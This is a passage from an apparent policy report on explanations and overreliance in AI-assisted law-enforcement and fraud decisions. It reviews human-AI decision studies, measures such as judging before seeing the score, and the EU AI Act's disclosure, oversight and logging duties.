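Other experiments have had worse results. Alufaisan and colleagues report that in a study of property valuations by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, explanations overloaded people with information and made them less able to detect the AI's mistakes. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 report by Bansal and colleagues that people accepted advice more readily when it was explained but were no more accurate.

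An explanation can make officers accept more advice, both right and wrong, and still improve their decisions overall. Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no advice and is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without an explanation, officers follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so they make 56 + 10 = 66 right decisions. If an explanation makes them ten percentage points more likely to follow either kind, they make 64 + 8 = 72 right decisions, but overreliance, the share of wrong advice they follow, rises from 50% to 60%. A supplier could advertise the better decisions even though the people wrongly flagged would be worse off. If the tool were right only half of the time, the same increase in compliance would not add any right decisions.

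Selten and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can either reduce or increase overreliance. In a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues, explanations enabled people to spot an algorithm's mistakes. Van der Waa and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations can persuade people to follow incorrect recommendations.

### Telling people that the tool is biased

Most explanations cover why a person received a score. Daish and colleagues instead tried a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased for or against an ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. A warning about where errors are likely might help officers catch them more than a list of reasons would.

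The researchers asked 48 lay participants to grant or deny parole to invented candidates based on the COMPAS data. Each participant judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart, in varying order. Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and half of the recommendations were right.

Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout, but the AI could still have influenced participants' decisions. Suppose a participant is right 60% of the time when she works alone, 75% of the time when the AI's advice is right, and 45% of the time when it is wrong. If the advice is right half of the time, she still scores 60%, although the AI has influenced many of her decisions.

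The study's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. On average, a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates differed by 27 percentage points working alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart. But such a gap tends to shrink as the number of decisions grows. By luck alone, someone who treated both groups identically and was right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but the observed gaps are close to what luck would produce. The chart may have helped, but the experiment would need equal numbers of decisions in each condition to show it.

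Another of their results has the same problem. Of the candidates refused parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45% to 53% and then 63%. A participant who refuses two of eight candidates can only score 0%, 50% or 100%, so averages over such short series are unreliable.

### When software argues its case

Language models can write a reasoned argument for any recommendation, and this may persuade people more than a bar chart does. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their study, 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a competition for social innovations, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw both the recommendation and the model's reasons for it.

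Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by a consulting company, describes a study that used a panel of four experts as the standard. Evaluators who received AI advice, with or without written reasons, agreed with it about 75% of the time, while those who worked alone reached the same verdict as the AI 54% of the time. The written reasons therefore cannot have added much to overall agreement. They mattered mainly when the model recommended rejection, because evaluators who read reasons to reject an entry were especially likely to do so, even when the experts wanted to keep it.

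The researchers changed their account of the benefits between versions. In the 2025 version, both groups with AI advice made better decisions than evaluators who worked alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the unexplained recommendations improved decisions. Neither version reports that adding explanations improved decisions more than recommendations alone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) cites the later result as grounds for withholding written explanations altogether when people screen ideas.

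That advice goes too far for enforcement. A person whom an inspector investigates may have a right to know why, and someone has to be able to review the decision afterwards, whereas an entrant whose idea fails has only lost a competition. The expert panel that judged which ideas were promising may also have been wrong about some of them.

The finding about rejections is harder to dismiss. Okoone reports that the researchers think persuasive explanations might be useful in fraud detection because they would make people more cautious. But that caution can harm claimants. An inspector who reads a fluent argument that a file looks suspicious may open more files and find more fraud, but she will also investigate more people who did nothing wrong. In a service that protects victims, a fluent argument that a woman is safe could do even more harm.

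Doctors may be open to the same influence. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on research in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at medical images with help from an AI. In some situations, adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation did more harm than good.

### Why reasons persuade

An explanation method produces reasons for wrong scores as well as right ones, so the presence of an explanation doesn't show that a score is right. An officer who relies on a tool more because it gives explanations is treating them as a sign that the tool is accurate.

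Lane and colleagues found that evaluators were more likely to agree with the model when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, which suggests that they used coherence as a shortcut. In the later version that Wright quotes, the researchers conclude that evaluators relied on the text instead of checking independently. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that their participants may have overestimated how well they understood the AI after reading an explanation.

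The content of an explanation can still help an officer spot wrong scores if those scores tend to come with odd reasons. Suppose a tool is right in 70 of 100 cases, and an officer finds the reasons plausible in 63 of those 70 but in only 18 of the other 30. If she accepts the score when the reasons seem plausible and decides the opposite when they don't, she is right in 63 + 12 = 75 cases. That is five more than the tool, because she noticed reasons that made no sense, such as a face match that depends on a baseball cap.

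Now suppose a language model rewrites the reasons so well that she finds 95% of them plausible, whether the score is right or wrong. She accepts 66.5 of the 70 right scores and catches 1.5 of the 30 wrong ones, so she is right in 68 cases. Following the tool blindly would have made her right in 70. The rewriting made each explanation more convincing but removed the differences that had helped her tell right scores from wrong ones. A service that judges explanations by how much officers like them could easily make this mistake.

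An officer's own beliefs affect what she finds plausible. If she already thinks Adam is dangerous, his three arrests will seem a good reason for a high score, and she will have little motive to look them up. An explanation can therefore leave selective adherence in place or even strengthen it. The Dutch officers' ratings fit this only partly. Explanations seemed to raise trust slightly when the advice went against police judgement and not at all when it agreed, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

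### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues, and separately Fok and Weld, have argued that explanations reduce overreliance when they make the advice easier to verify. An officer who has to read a 60-page file to test a score will usually just accept the score, but she may check it if the explanation points to the one page that matters.

Whether people can check an explanation could account for some of the mixed results. Alufaisan and colleagues note that explanations improved decisions in experiments on the fat content of pictured food and on whether hotel reviews were genuine, but brought no benefit, or did harm, in experiments on reoffending, loans, property values and incomes. Someone who reads that a meal is high in fat because of the avocado can look for the avocado in the picture, but someone who reads that a man will reoffend because of his age has no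 similar way to check the prediction. The hotel reviews fit less well, since a reader can't verify that a review is fake either. Alufaisan and colleagues suggest instead that explanations help when the material is intuitive, which would account for both the food and the hotel results.

An officer can't check a forecast of crime when she makes her decision. If the score gives Adam a 31% risk of arrest, no document will show whether he will be arrested. But she can check the inputs to the forecast, such as his number of past arrests. An explanation that names these inputs and links each to its source makes checking easier. "High risk because of his criminal history" doesn't make it easier, and neither did the one-sentence reasons in the Dutch experiment.

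Enforcement tools differ in how much can be checked:

- A fraud inspector can compare a claimant's stated income with the employer's records before she accuses anyone. The tool says that something may already have happened, so evidence of it may exist.
- A detective can compare a face match with other footage, bank records or a witness. This would have cleared Angela Lipps.
- An officer using VioGén can go back over the answers with the woman, but cannot verify whether the man will attack her.
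- A commander who sees a crime forecast can look at the past reports behind it, although reports that nobody made will be missing.

Explanations should therefore help fraud inspectors and detectives most, provided they point to evidence outside the tool. No experiment has tested this with either group.

Making scores easier to check doesn't guarantee that officers will check more. Suppose an officer has one hour to check 20 files whose scores she must act on. Mistakes are equally likely in every file, and reading a whole file takes 30 minutes and reveals any mistake in it. She can read two files, so on average she catches 10% of the mistakes.

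Then the service gives her a screen that lists the most important entries for each person, with links. Checking these takes five minutes per file, so she gets through 12 of the 20 files, or 60%. If a third of all mistakes are in the listed entries, she catches 60% × ⅓ = 20% of all mistakes. The explanation has doubled the number of mistakes she finds, although she no longer reads any file in full.

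But if the listed reasons convince her that most scores are sound, she may check only three files and spend the rest of the hour on other work. She then catches 15% × ⅓ = 5% of the mistakes, half as many as she did without an explanation. The same screen can therefore reduce or increase overreliance, depending on whether the officer uses the time she saves to check more files.

### The accuracy of officer and tool together

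These catch rates bear on the choice between a black box and an interpretable model. The comparisons in Kentucky and Georgia measured each model alone, but the people in the files are affected by the decisions that officers make with a model. For yes-or-no advice, the share of right decisions is

a × r + (1 − a) × c,

where a is the share of advice that is right, r the share of right advice that officers accept, and c the share of wrong advice that they catch. Overreliance is 1 − c and underreliance is 1 − r.

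Suppose a black-box model is right 72% of the time and an interpretable model 70%, and officers accept 95% of the right advice from either. With the black-box model, they catch 10% of the wrong advice. With the interpretable model, they may catch more because they can see which entries to check, or less because they find its reasons persuasive.

| Tool | Tool alone | Wrong advice caught | Right decisions |
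|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 72% | 10% | 71.2% |
| Interpretable model, officers check more | 70% | 20% | 72.5% |
| Interpretable model, officers check less | 70% | 5% | 68.0% |

The less accurate model leads to better decisions in one case and clearly worse ones in the other. Officers would have to catch about 15.7% of the less accurate model's wrong advice for the two tools to lead to equally good decisions. A developer who reports only that the black box is two percentage points more accurate leaves out how much wrong advice officers catch, and so does a critic who assumes that officers will catch more errors because they can read the model.

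In the black-box row, officers make the results slightly worse. If they had followed every recommendation, they would have been right 72% of the time. They reject 5% of the right advice, which lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and the errors they catch raise it by only 2.8. To improve on the black box, they would have to catch about 13% of its wrong advice. In practice, it is common for people with AI help to do worse than the AI alone. Daish and colleagues describe a large body of recent work with this result, and in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, only 14 of the 200 people who had help were more accurate than their AI.

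Officers may also be unable to reach a catch rate of 20%, because most wrong forecasts of reoffending do not come from mistakes that anyone could find in a file. If 30 of 100 forecasts turn out wrong, perhaps 25 are wrong because a man with a low risk reoffended or a man with a high risk did not, and the other five because an entry was false or missing. An officer who found all five would have a catch rate of 17%, just enough to make up for the interpretable model's lower accuracy. If bad records caused ten of the 30 errors, her catch rate could be at most 33%. An interpretable model is therefore most useful where the records are poor and officers know things that are not in them.

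Officers who become more suspicious also reject more right advice, which does more harm when the tool is usually right. With the interpretable model, catching one more percentage point of the wrong advice adds 0.3 percentage points to the share of right decisions, while rejecting one more percentage point of the right advice subtracts 0.7. If the checks that raise the catch rate to 20% also lower acceptance of right advice from 95% to 92%, the share of right decisions is 70.4% instead of 72.5%, which is lower than with the black box. Even 95% acceptance is optimistic, since hotline workers in Allegheny County overrode about a third of the mandatory labels.

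The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which few services would accept. A police force might tolerate a lower share of right decisions if the extra errors were unneeded visits and the errors it avoided were missed attacks on women whom the tool had rated as low risk. It would then have to measure r and c separately for high and low scores. The experiment with innovation evaluators suggests that the values for high and low scores can change differently, since the written reasons mainly affected recommendations to reject.

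## What else keeps officers from relying on the tool too much?

A service can change how officers work with the score without changing the score or its explanation. It can require officers to decide before they see the score, slow them down, or give them evidence without a recommendation. It can also change their training, their workload and the rules on what they must record. Researchers have tested several of these measures, mostly on lay people. The measures that reduce overreliance also tend to make people reject more good advice.

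### Judging the case before seeing the score

The officer reads the file and records her own estimate before seeing the tool's. For Adam, she might enter "low risk" and lock the entry before the software shows 31%. This order is meant to prevent anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first figure they see. Under the Dutch procedure for OxRec, probation officers were similarly supposed to finish their own investigation first.

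In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects professionals doing familiar work. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs, with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. One group saw the AI's results together with the X-ray. The other group had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's results.

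The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed a diagnosis they had entered, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. Judging first did not take them longer. The other group agreed more often with the AI, which was more accurate than the radiologists, but this made the group only marginally more accurate because it also followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

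Judging first therefore made people more independent, but apparently no better at telling good advice from bad. The order made little difference for findings that were critical or life-threatening to the animal. If police behave similarly, the order will matter least in cases that officers already regard as dangerous and most in routine ones.

People may stick to a first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to reverse a decision and that reversing one leads to more regret, even when it improves the results. An officer might also worry that a defence lawyer will ask why she changed her mind. A service could reduce that worry by telling her it expects some first estimates to change.

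Police may be especially reluctant to change a judgment they have already made. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023), a summary of the Dutch escape-route experiment, overstates the result by saying that officers trusted the AI only when it confirmed what they already thought. But officers who already favour their own view could favour it more once they have written it down.

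Officers also can't judge a case first when the tool chooses which cases they look at. A tax inspector can't form an opinion on 10,000 files before software picks 500 of them, but she can form one on each of the 500 if the software hides the reasons for the selection until she has read the file.

### Making people stop and think

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these functions on 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and then chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

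One design made participants decide before they saw the advice, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups either saw the advice and an explanation immediately or had no AI. The table covers the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forced to reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its advice | – | 64% | 48% |
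| AI wrong: chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions: chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Reflection reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people would still have done much better without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed. By our calculation from the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people chose correctly on about 72% of questions if they saw its advice immediately and about 67% if they had to reflect. The researchers did not test that difference, but it suggests that the gain when the AI was wrong was partly offset by a loss when it was right. For the complete answer, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

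The three designs did not differ significantly from each other. A service that can't arrange for officers to judge first therefore has some reason to try a simple delay.

Participants found the reflective designs more complex. Across the experiment, people who liked or trusted a design more did worse when the AI was wrong, so a service that chooses a design by asking its users could easily choose the wrong one. But it can't ignore their opinions. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that ease of use is very important to Dutch police employees, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance.

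The benefit also depended partly on personality. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, reflection raised the share of fully correct answers on questions the AI got wrong from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier task of choosing what to remove. Participants answered only a dozen scored questions with each design, but an officer would see the same prompt thousands of times and might learn to click through it.

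### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed that software should help people test their own answers instead of recommending one. He calls this evaluative AI. The officer picks a possibility, such as "Adam will be arrested again", and the software shows the evidence for and against it.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of

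share of cases with this fact when the possibility is true ÷ share with this fact when it is false.

Suppose 40% of people whom police later arrested had missed a court date, compared with 16% of the others. The ratio is 2.5, and its natural logarithm gives a missed date a weight of +0.92 towards a new arrest. If 30% of those arrested had a steady job, compared with 60% of the others, the ratio is 0.5 and a steady job has a weight of −0.69. For a man with both, the weights add up to +0.22, which multiplies the odds of a new arrest by 1.25. His risk would rise only from a base rate of 20% to about 24%. An officer who sees both facts may be less inclined to focus on the missed date. However, adding the weights assumes the facts are independent. If people without steady jobs miss court more often, the sum partly counts the same thing twice.

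The researchers tested the idea on lay people, who judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence behind it. A second group saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the first and overrelied less, but it underrelied slightly more. It underrelied less than the second group.

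That result is promising for a design that leaves the decision to the officer, but choosing among three price ranges for a house is an easier case than forecasting one of two outcomes. When the only possibilities are "arrest" and "no arrest", evidence for one is evidence against the other, so an officer who adds up the weights can work out the recommendation that the designer removed.

Le and colleagues also found that participants with evidence on every option concentrated on it and used their own background knowledge less. This could be harmful in policing, where the officer's main contribution may be knowing about a threat that isn't in the records. The screen should therefore let her add facts and set aside evidence she considers irrelevant. The researchers' formula already allows her to set evidence aside, because it multiplies each weight by a number that expresses its importance.

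### Giving help in stages

A service could also show officers the score first and the explanation later, and ask them for a decision after each step. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* tested this approach using visual puzzles with 27 master's students.

| | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
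| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made the students more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. When the AI disagreed with a student's first answer, 82% of the least confident students switched to its answer, compared with 36% of the most confident. Being confident in a first judgement can thus lead people to reject advice, whether it is good or bad.

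Every student went through all three stages, so the experiment can't show whether staging works better than showing everything at once. A force could still use the same stages to find out which part of its screen only adds confidence. The answer may vary with the task. In a separate test with 80 students and written logic questions, explanations from a language model raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%, and the share of AI errors that students corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. A reader can check a written argument against the words of the question, which is harder to do with a visual puzzle.

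### Training and feedback

People learn when to doubt a tool by finding out when it was wrong, but officers seldom find out. A two-year forecast can't be checked for two years, and by then the officer may have another job. The service may also have changed the outcome by acting on the score.

The officer hears about the men who are arrested again but not about those who aren't. Suppose she handles 100 men, of whom the tool rates 20 high risk and 80 low risk, and police later arrest six of the high-risk men and four of the low-risk men. Hearing that four of the ten arrests were of men rated low risk, she may conclude that a low score means little. She doesn't hear that the other 76 men with low scores, 95% of that group, had no new arrest. A regular report on outcomes for everyone in each risk band would correct her impression.

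Training can provide quicker feedback by using old files with known outcomes. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a doctoral thesis, tested a tutorial meant to help people judge their own skill at logic problems and an exercise in finding faults in an AI that detects fake reviews. It concludes that misjudging the AI's competence can cause overreliance, while misjudging one's own can cause underreliance. A course that covers only the tool's mistakes could therefore leave officers too sure of themselves.

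Neither exercise involved police work. A force could adapt the second by planting a duplicate arrest in some practice files and telling officers immediately which ones they had missed. A duplicate is certainly wrong, so trainers would not have to wait for an outcome, as they would with a forecast. The force should tell officers how common such errors are in real files. If half of the practice files contain a duplicate but only one in 20 real files does, the course will teach officers to be too suspicious.

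### Workload and time

*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 34 people who tried to recognise objects in blurred images while a cap of electrodes measured their brain activity. They had six seconds to answer, then saw the AI's answer and had six more seconds to keep or change their own. The AI was right 80% of the time. In half of the trials, participants also saw a heat map.

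Participants' odds of resisting wrong advice were about a tenth as high under high mental workload as under low workload. Someone who resisted 90% of wrong advice on easy images would therefore resist slightly under half of it on hard ones. Participants were no better at accepting right advice under high workload, so they did not simply defer to the AI more. On easy images, people and AI together did better than either alone, but on hard ones they did worse than the AI alone. The heat maps had no significant effect in either case.

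All participants had given their own answer first, but they still relied too much on the AI. Someone who has no idea what an image shows can only compare the AI's answer with a guess. Judging first may therefore help least in hard cases, where services most want a tool.

In this experiment, workload came from the difficulty of the image, so the experiment did not test what happens when an officer has 40 files instead of 20, or reaches the end of a night shift. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) varied time directly, giving people 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per decision, and included cases in which the AI was wrong but participants knew enough to correct it. Even 25 seconds is too short to open a case file, so a police force would have to repeat the test with minutes or hours.

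Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues suggest giving AI a different role in hard decisions. They describe software that guides pathologists to the parts of a tissue image worth examining without suggesting whether there is cancer. A fraud service could similarly highlight two income figures that don't match and leave out the fraud score.

### Written reasons

Services often require a reason only when an officer overrides the score, as the Dutch probation service did with OxRec. If each reason takes ten minutes to write, an officer who disagrees with the tool on six of her 20 files can save an hour by accepting its scores anyway.

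Requiring a reason for accepting the score as well would remove that incentive, but at ten minutes per file, an officer with 20 files would need more than three hours. Asking for one or two sentences per file would be more realistic. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists asking for reasons to accept or reject advice among the methods that have reduced overreliance. An officer could still write "agree with score" 20 times, so the service should ask for a fact that she checked outside the tool. To compare the two rules, the service could randomly assign teams to one or the other and give all of them practice files with planted errors.

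### Officers, tasks and organisations

*Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) draws on research at the Netherlands Police Lab for Artificial Intelligence to propose a model of reliance in police work. In this model, explanations are one of several influences on whether an officer relies on a tool appropriately. The others lie in the officer, the task and the organisation. Studies described earlier give examples of each.

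| Level | Example | What a service could change |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Students who were sure of their first answer seldom adopted the AI's | Show officers how accurate their own past estimates were |
| Task | People resisted much less wrong advice on hard images | Ask a second officer to review hard cases |
| Organisation | Probation officers had to explain only their disagreements with OxRec | Ask for a short reason in every case |

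The model shows what to examine in a particular workplace but does not estimate how much each factor matters. It implies that the same explanation could work in a fraud office, where staff have time to check files, but fail in a busy police station.

It also lets officers cross-check the advice instead of simply following or rejecting it. Most experiments on reliance leave this option out. Fogliato and colleagues offered something similar, a colleague's second opinion, and people who judged first were less interested in it. A service that introduces the procedure should therefore decide in advance which disagreements go to a colleague, rather than leave that choice to an officer who has just committed to a judgment.

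### What to log

To find out whether any of these measures works, a service needs a record of each case:

- the officer's first judgement, with a time stamp from before the score appeared
- the score, the explanation on her screen, the inputs and the software version
- the documents she opened and any colleague she consulted
- her final decision and her reason for it
- what the service then did, and the later outcome.

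The officer's first judgement shows whether the tool changed her mind. An auditor can use the inputs to recalculate the score, which is how researchers discovered what the Allegheny hotline workers had done with faulty scores. Recalculation reveals data and software errors even when police protection has made the outcome impossible to interpret, but it can't reveal a wrong forecast based on correct data.

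Scores with more than two levels complicate the count. Suppose an officer first rates a woman's risk as high, VioGén rates it low, and the officer settles on medium. Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, who used images with four possible answers, excluded cases in which the final answer matched neither the first answer nor the AI's. This is reasonable for objects, which have no order, but with risk levels it would exclude officers who moved only part of the way to the tool's rating. The service should therefore also measure how far officers move towards that rating.

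The service must also find out what happened in cases where it took no action. A fraud office, for example, will not discover the fraud its tool missed unless it inspects a random sample of unflagged files as well as the flagged ones. The service needs about 100 wrong scores to estimate overreliance to within ten percentage points. If the tool is wrong in one file in five, that means about 500 files with known outcomes, which a large service could collect in a few months. The service should not use the log to rank individual officers, because most of them will have seen only a handful of wrong scores.

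## What do the rules require a tool to disclose and explain?

Services that keep such a log today mostly do so by choice. From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will require developers to build automatic logging into many enforcement tools and to disclose the tools' accuracy. The Act divides its duties between the "provider", who develops a tool, and the "deployer", the service that uses it. A police force that builds its own tool has both sets of duties.

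### Which tools does the AI Act cover?

The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes heavy duties on others, which it calls high-risk and lists in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply that list to examples, many of which resemble the tools described here.

| Tool | Status in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Reoffending score for someone under arrest or already convicted | High-risk |
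| Score for a woman's risk of further domestic violence | High-risk |
| Score that sends a traveller to further checks at the border | High-risk |
| Fraud flag on a claim for essential benefits | High-risk |
| Tax or customs check with no criminal purpose | Outside the law-enforcement category |
| Crime map that does not assess individuals | Not high-risk |
| Crime prediction based solely on a person's profile or personality | Banned |

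A supplier can't avoid the high-risk category by leaving the decision to an officer. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a tool is for. The Act exempts some tools that do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people, which means evaluating them by automated processing of their personal data. Software that only checks a probation officer's form for inconsistent dates would be exempt, so a program that spotted Adam's duplicate arrest could also be exempt from the duties that apply to the tool that scored him.

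The rules treat fraud inspection unevenly. An inspector might use the same method to pick which benefit claims and tax returns to check, but normally only the benefits tool would be high-risk. The Commission's examples of essential benefits include family benefits and childcare, which was the subject of one Dutch scandal, but not student grants, which were the subject of the other. The list is only illustrative, however.

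According to *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, the ban on individual crime prediction took effect in February 2025. The draft guidelines, however, treat a prediction as lawful if it supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. On this reading, police could score Adam after arresting him, but would probably break the law if they ran the same formula on everyone in his district to decide whom to watch.

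A critic could reply that Adam's arrest is evidence about the offence he may already have committed, while the forecast of his next offence still comes from his age and record. If the EU's Court of Justice agreed, the ban would reach many more reoffending tools. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) say that they are not binding and that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

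It is also unclear whether a points table counts as AI. The Act covers systems that infer their outputs from inputs, and its preamble excludes rules written entirely by people. Adam's table is hard to classify because a statistical method might have produced its weights. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of long-established methods such as logistic regression. A supplier whose table fell outside the Act would have no disclosure duties under it, even if the table made more mistakes than a black box the Act covers.

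### What must the supplier tell the service?

Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk tool to make it transparent enough for the service to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must include:

- the tool's purpose
- the accuracy that testing found, the metrics, and foreseeable circumstances that could change it
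- foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse
- "where applicable", what the tool can do to help explain its output
- "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups
- "when appropriate", details of the input data or the data used to build and test it
- the measures for human oversight.

This covers much of what an officer needs to know about accuracy, but the Act leaves the choice of metric open. The supplier of the invented screening tool could declare the tool's 79.5% accuracy without disclosing that five in six flagged people will not offend. The service could object that it can't interpret a flag without the second figure, but it would do better to demand that figure, and the base rate behind it, before signing the contract.

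The two qualifiers leave room for dispute. If a black box cannot explain its scores, the supplier may claim that there is nothing to describe. The Act has no presumption in favour of interpretable models like the one Garrett and Rudin want for American courts. A supplier would find it harder to argue that reporting results by group is inappropriate for a tool that scores people for the police, though the supplier makes that judgement first.

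Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the tool's life but sets no minimum, so an AUC of 0.65 might be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. The duty applies to the whole system, so it covers software defects like OxRec's as well as the formula.

### What must officers and affected people receive?

Nothing in Article 13 puts these figures on the officer's screen. Article 14 comes closer, because it requires the supplier to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

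- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the tool.

These duties are meant to make good oversight possible, but an officer may be fully aware of automation bias and still have only three minutes to review each file. A supplier might try to meet the awareness requirement with a warning banner. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to measure how often officers follow wrong scores.

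Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching a database for the face of someone caught on camera. Two competent people must separately verify a match before the service acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can exempt police and border services if they consider this disproportionate. Even where the rule applies, the check works only if the two people have the right pictures. In Fargo, both might have confirmed that Angela Lipps resembled the photograph on the fake card.

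Article 26 requires the service to follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs need not include the officer's judgement before seeing the score, so a service that wants to measure overreliance has to record that itself.

Another article, which already applies, covers training. Lawmakers weakened it in 2026. Services must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of it (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

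Article 26 also requires a service to tell people when it uses a high-risk tool to make or assist a decision about them. For law enforcement, the notice rules in police data protection law apply instead, and these allow more secrecy.

Article 86 goes further by giving people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that are based on the output of most Annex III tools, have legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The service must explain the tool's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Both a woman whom police decline to protect after a low score and a man whom they supervise more closely could use this right. They would be entitled to learn how the officer used the score, but not necessarily how the model calculated it.

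EU law, or national law that complies with it, can make exceptions to the right, so a country could restrict explanations that would expose an investigation. The right also applies only where no other EU law already provides it.

The rules give the public the least information. The Act creates an EU database of high-risk systems, but suppliers and services register tools for policing, migration and border control in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. They register benefit-fraud tools in the public section.

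### When do these duties begin?

Annex III tools originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for these tools, including those in Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, until 2 December 2027, but did not rewrite those articles. It cites late technical standards and late preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the Act.

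Many tools have longer to comply. Under the amended transition rule, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a system already in use before that date comes under the Act only once its design changes significantly. If public authorities use it, it must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A police force that introduces a tool in November 2027 could therefore have more than two and a half years to comply, while a force that buys the same tool new a month later could not wait. Spain's planned model for VioGén might count as a significant change, which would bring that system under the Act.

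Article 86 belongs to a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. If a person asked for an explanation now, the service would probably dispute their right to one.

The supporting documents are unfinished. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the European Commission extended the consultation on its draft guidelines to 23 July 2026 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission has also asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on subjects including transparency, human oversight and accuracy. A supplier that follows an officially published standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

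CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). By October of that year they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its author has since updated. The others were still in development. Until they appear, suppliers have no agreed European standard for which accuracy figures to declare.

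### Data protection law and three EU rulings

Data protection law already applies, whether or not a tool counts as AI. Police, prosecutors and probation services come under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 when they deal with crimes or criminal penalties. Benefit offices and most tax and immigration officials come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Article 11 of the Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on the person or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. The preamble adds a right to an explanation, but a preamble alone does not create a duty. Article 11 doesn't apply when an officer genuinely makes the decision.

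The Directive also gives people access to the data that police hold on them. Adam could use this to find the duplicate arrest and have it corrected. Unlike the GDPR, the Directive gives him no express right to information about the logic of an automated decision. Police can withhold information when disclosure would obstruct an investigation or endanger public security. If they do, Adam can ask the data protection authority to check on his behalf.

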